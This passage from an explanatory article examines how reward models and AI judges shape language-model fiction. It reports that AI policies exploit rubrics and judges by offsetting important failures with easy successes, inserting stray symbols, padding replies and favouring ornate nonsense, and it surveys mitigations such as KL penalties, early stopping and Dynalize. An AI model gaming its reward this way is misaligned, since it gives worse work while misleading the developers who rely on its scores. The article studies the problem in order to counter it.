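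Adding up scores across criteria also lets a policy offset an important failure with easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this made medical answers less appropriate than the untrained model's, although they covered more of the rubric. It proposes grouping criteria that must be met together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly changes which criteria count.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on rubric scores raised a measure of repetition in its stories from 11.5 to 13.6. Training on the model's own checks led it to insert stray symbols into its stories. The paper's own method, which gradually changes the rubrics and compares outputs in pairs, reduced repetition to 7.5.

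### What AI fiction looks like

"Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, described the fiction of DeepSeek's R1 model as overloaded with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that impress the reader at once. Scott Alexander discussed the essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026. In one of his examples, a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound has "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". Many of these phrases join something abstract to something physical, and shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats keep recurring.

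Another example comes from *AI can't write good fiction*, a post whose author asked DeepSeek for a story good enough for the flash fiction magazine *SmokeLong*. In the story, Clara's shadow starts "unspooling from her feet" one morning and lies coiled under the kitchen table like a snake made of smoke. The image may work once, but Alexander complains that such effects become grating when they appear every three sentences.

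In March 2025, OpenAI showed a story about AI and grief written by an experimental model trained for fiction. The narrator, an AI, admits to inventing the characters Mila and Kai and a field of marigolds, and compares absence and latency to "characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Alexander thinks phrases in this style are often coherent, and objects mainly to how frequently they occur.

Critics chose these examples, but Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, measured such habits systematically in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies and had a model write a prompt that each story could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote a total of 51,336 stories from those prompts.

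GPT-5.1 compared 600 of the stories and proposed questions about how they differed, such as how often a story jumps in time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 304 features, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded each one for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.84. These are some of the differences:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
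| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |
| The story has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The models spell out what a story means more than people do, but name feelings less. They give a frightened character a tight chest and a cold sweat, and then the narrator states the lesson. In *StoryScope*'s examples, a human writer might say that the character felt afraid.

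A classifier given only choices of this kind, and no features of style, scored 93.2% at separating human from AI stories (on a measure that weights both groups equally). When the researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwritten prose, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A developer who penalised stock phrases might therefore get cleaner sentences but the same tidy plots.

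The comparison favours people in some ways. Editors had already selected the human stories, and their writers chose their own ideas, whereas the models worked from a summary of someone else's idea. Language models also proposed and recorded the features. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) notes that *StoryScope*'s perspective features only partly capture what literary theorists mean by voice and point of view.

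### Did preference training cause these habits?

Alexander's explanation is that people with little training rated the models' stories, and the models learned a few superficial tricks that impress such readers. He compares this with a Kenyan writer's account of school essay exams, in which pupils earned marks for opening with a proverb and for writing that someone "strode purposefully" instead of walked. Pupils under pressure to impress examiners wrote prose that people now mistake for a chatbot's.

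The explanation is plausible but mostly inferred. Alexander says only that R1 and OpenAI's experimental model were "likely" trained with RLHF. *StoryScope* compares finished models with people, so it can't show when in training a habit began. Habits may also come from supervised fine-tuning, as with the lighthouses and the name Elias, which researchers traced to stories in one model's training data. A model may also have picked up the style from ornate writing in its pretraining data.

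To show that a reward caused a habit, researchers must compare a model before and after training, or compare the rewards given to outputs with and without the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

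OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin". As these words became more common in outputs produced with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. When developers train a later model on an earlier model's outputs, the later model can learn the habit without receiving the reward that caused it.

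Together with the spread of "galactic", this is good evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit nobody wanted. It doesn't show that people's preferences produced the phrases about liquid amber and empty kitchens. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the choices of casual readers and another on those of professional writers, and count such phrases before and after training.

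### Judges that admire nonsense

An AI judge could teach the same habits. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with a text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then added words for body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon until the text was close to nonsense.

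The models gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even when they reasoned before answering. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had changed the model to recognise them, which would be a reason to keep test texts private.

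Heilig's work has not yet been peer reviewed, and it tested judges without training a policy on their scores. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also doubted that people are very different from these judges. But a policy trained on such a judge's scores would be rewarded for ornate nonsense. This problem is separate from a judge's preference for its own writing, because Heilig wrote the nonsense himself.

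### What developers can do about it

A stronger KL penalty is the usual first defence. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

The formula for the best policy shows that the penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the starting model writes hollow poems 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.7 above the rest. With the penalty's weight at 0.1, the best policy writes hollow poems 92% of the time. At 0.5, it writes them only 4% of the time. But the higher weight would hold back a rare and brilliant kind of poem just as much, because the penalty depends only on how the probabilities change, not on whether the change improves the poems.

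Developers can also stop training when quality peaks. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, this would have kept the 4.1 points that the policy later lost. The reward did not show the decline, so the researchers could identify the peak only with a second measure of quality.

Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes, as with a panel of model judges. If two reward models each overrate 1% of poems, and their errors are independent, both would overrate only about one poem in 10,000. Rewarding each poem by the lower of its two scores would then leave the model being trained far fewer errors to exploit. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors.

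A different judge can at least help detect the problem. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy learned to get higher scores from a small model judge by writing very long replies and putting alternative lines of dialogue in brackets. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the policy learned other tricks.

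Researchers can retrain the reward model on the policy's current writing, as the early Pong results suggest. Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs on the bad habits they had found, and the policy still learned to exploit it. Regular retraining on new human comparisons may still work, since they corrected only the faults they already knew about.

In their own method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and their rewards every five training steps, looks for patterns that seem to raise the reward, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new output against the list and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies, much as RLMR subtracts points when an output breaks the prompt's rules. A story with a reward of 12 and three penalties would get 10.5. Penalties that no longer apply to any output drop off the list.

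With Dynalize, the writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without it. Dynalize therefore did better than stopping the other run at its peak would have. The policy also earned a lower reward from the original reward model, as expected if some of that reward had come from the habits. The penalty may also apply to a story that has good reason to use the word, such as one about a galactic empire.

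The remaining check is to have people read the policy's new work. *LongWriter-Zero* recommends regular human audits, and OpenAI learned of the goblins from users and employees because its usual tests had not detected them. No study of creative writing has yet measured how often such audits are needed. A small sample can catch a common habit. If a stock image appears in 20% of a policy's stories, a reader who sees 20 of them has a 93% chance of seeing it at least twice.

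How people read matters as much as how many stories they see. A goblin can be charming in one story, and a reader who skims may well enjoy the liquid amber. Auditors should read several stories by the same policy for different prompts, with enough time to ask what each striking phrase means. At least some auditors should be experienced writers, because experienced writers in the imitation study noticed clichés that other readers let pass.
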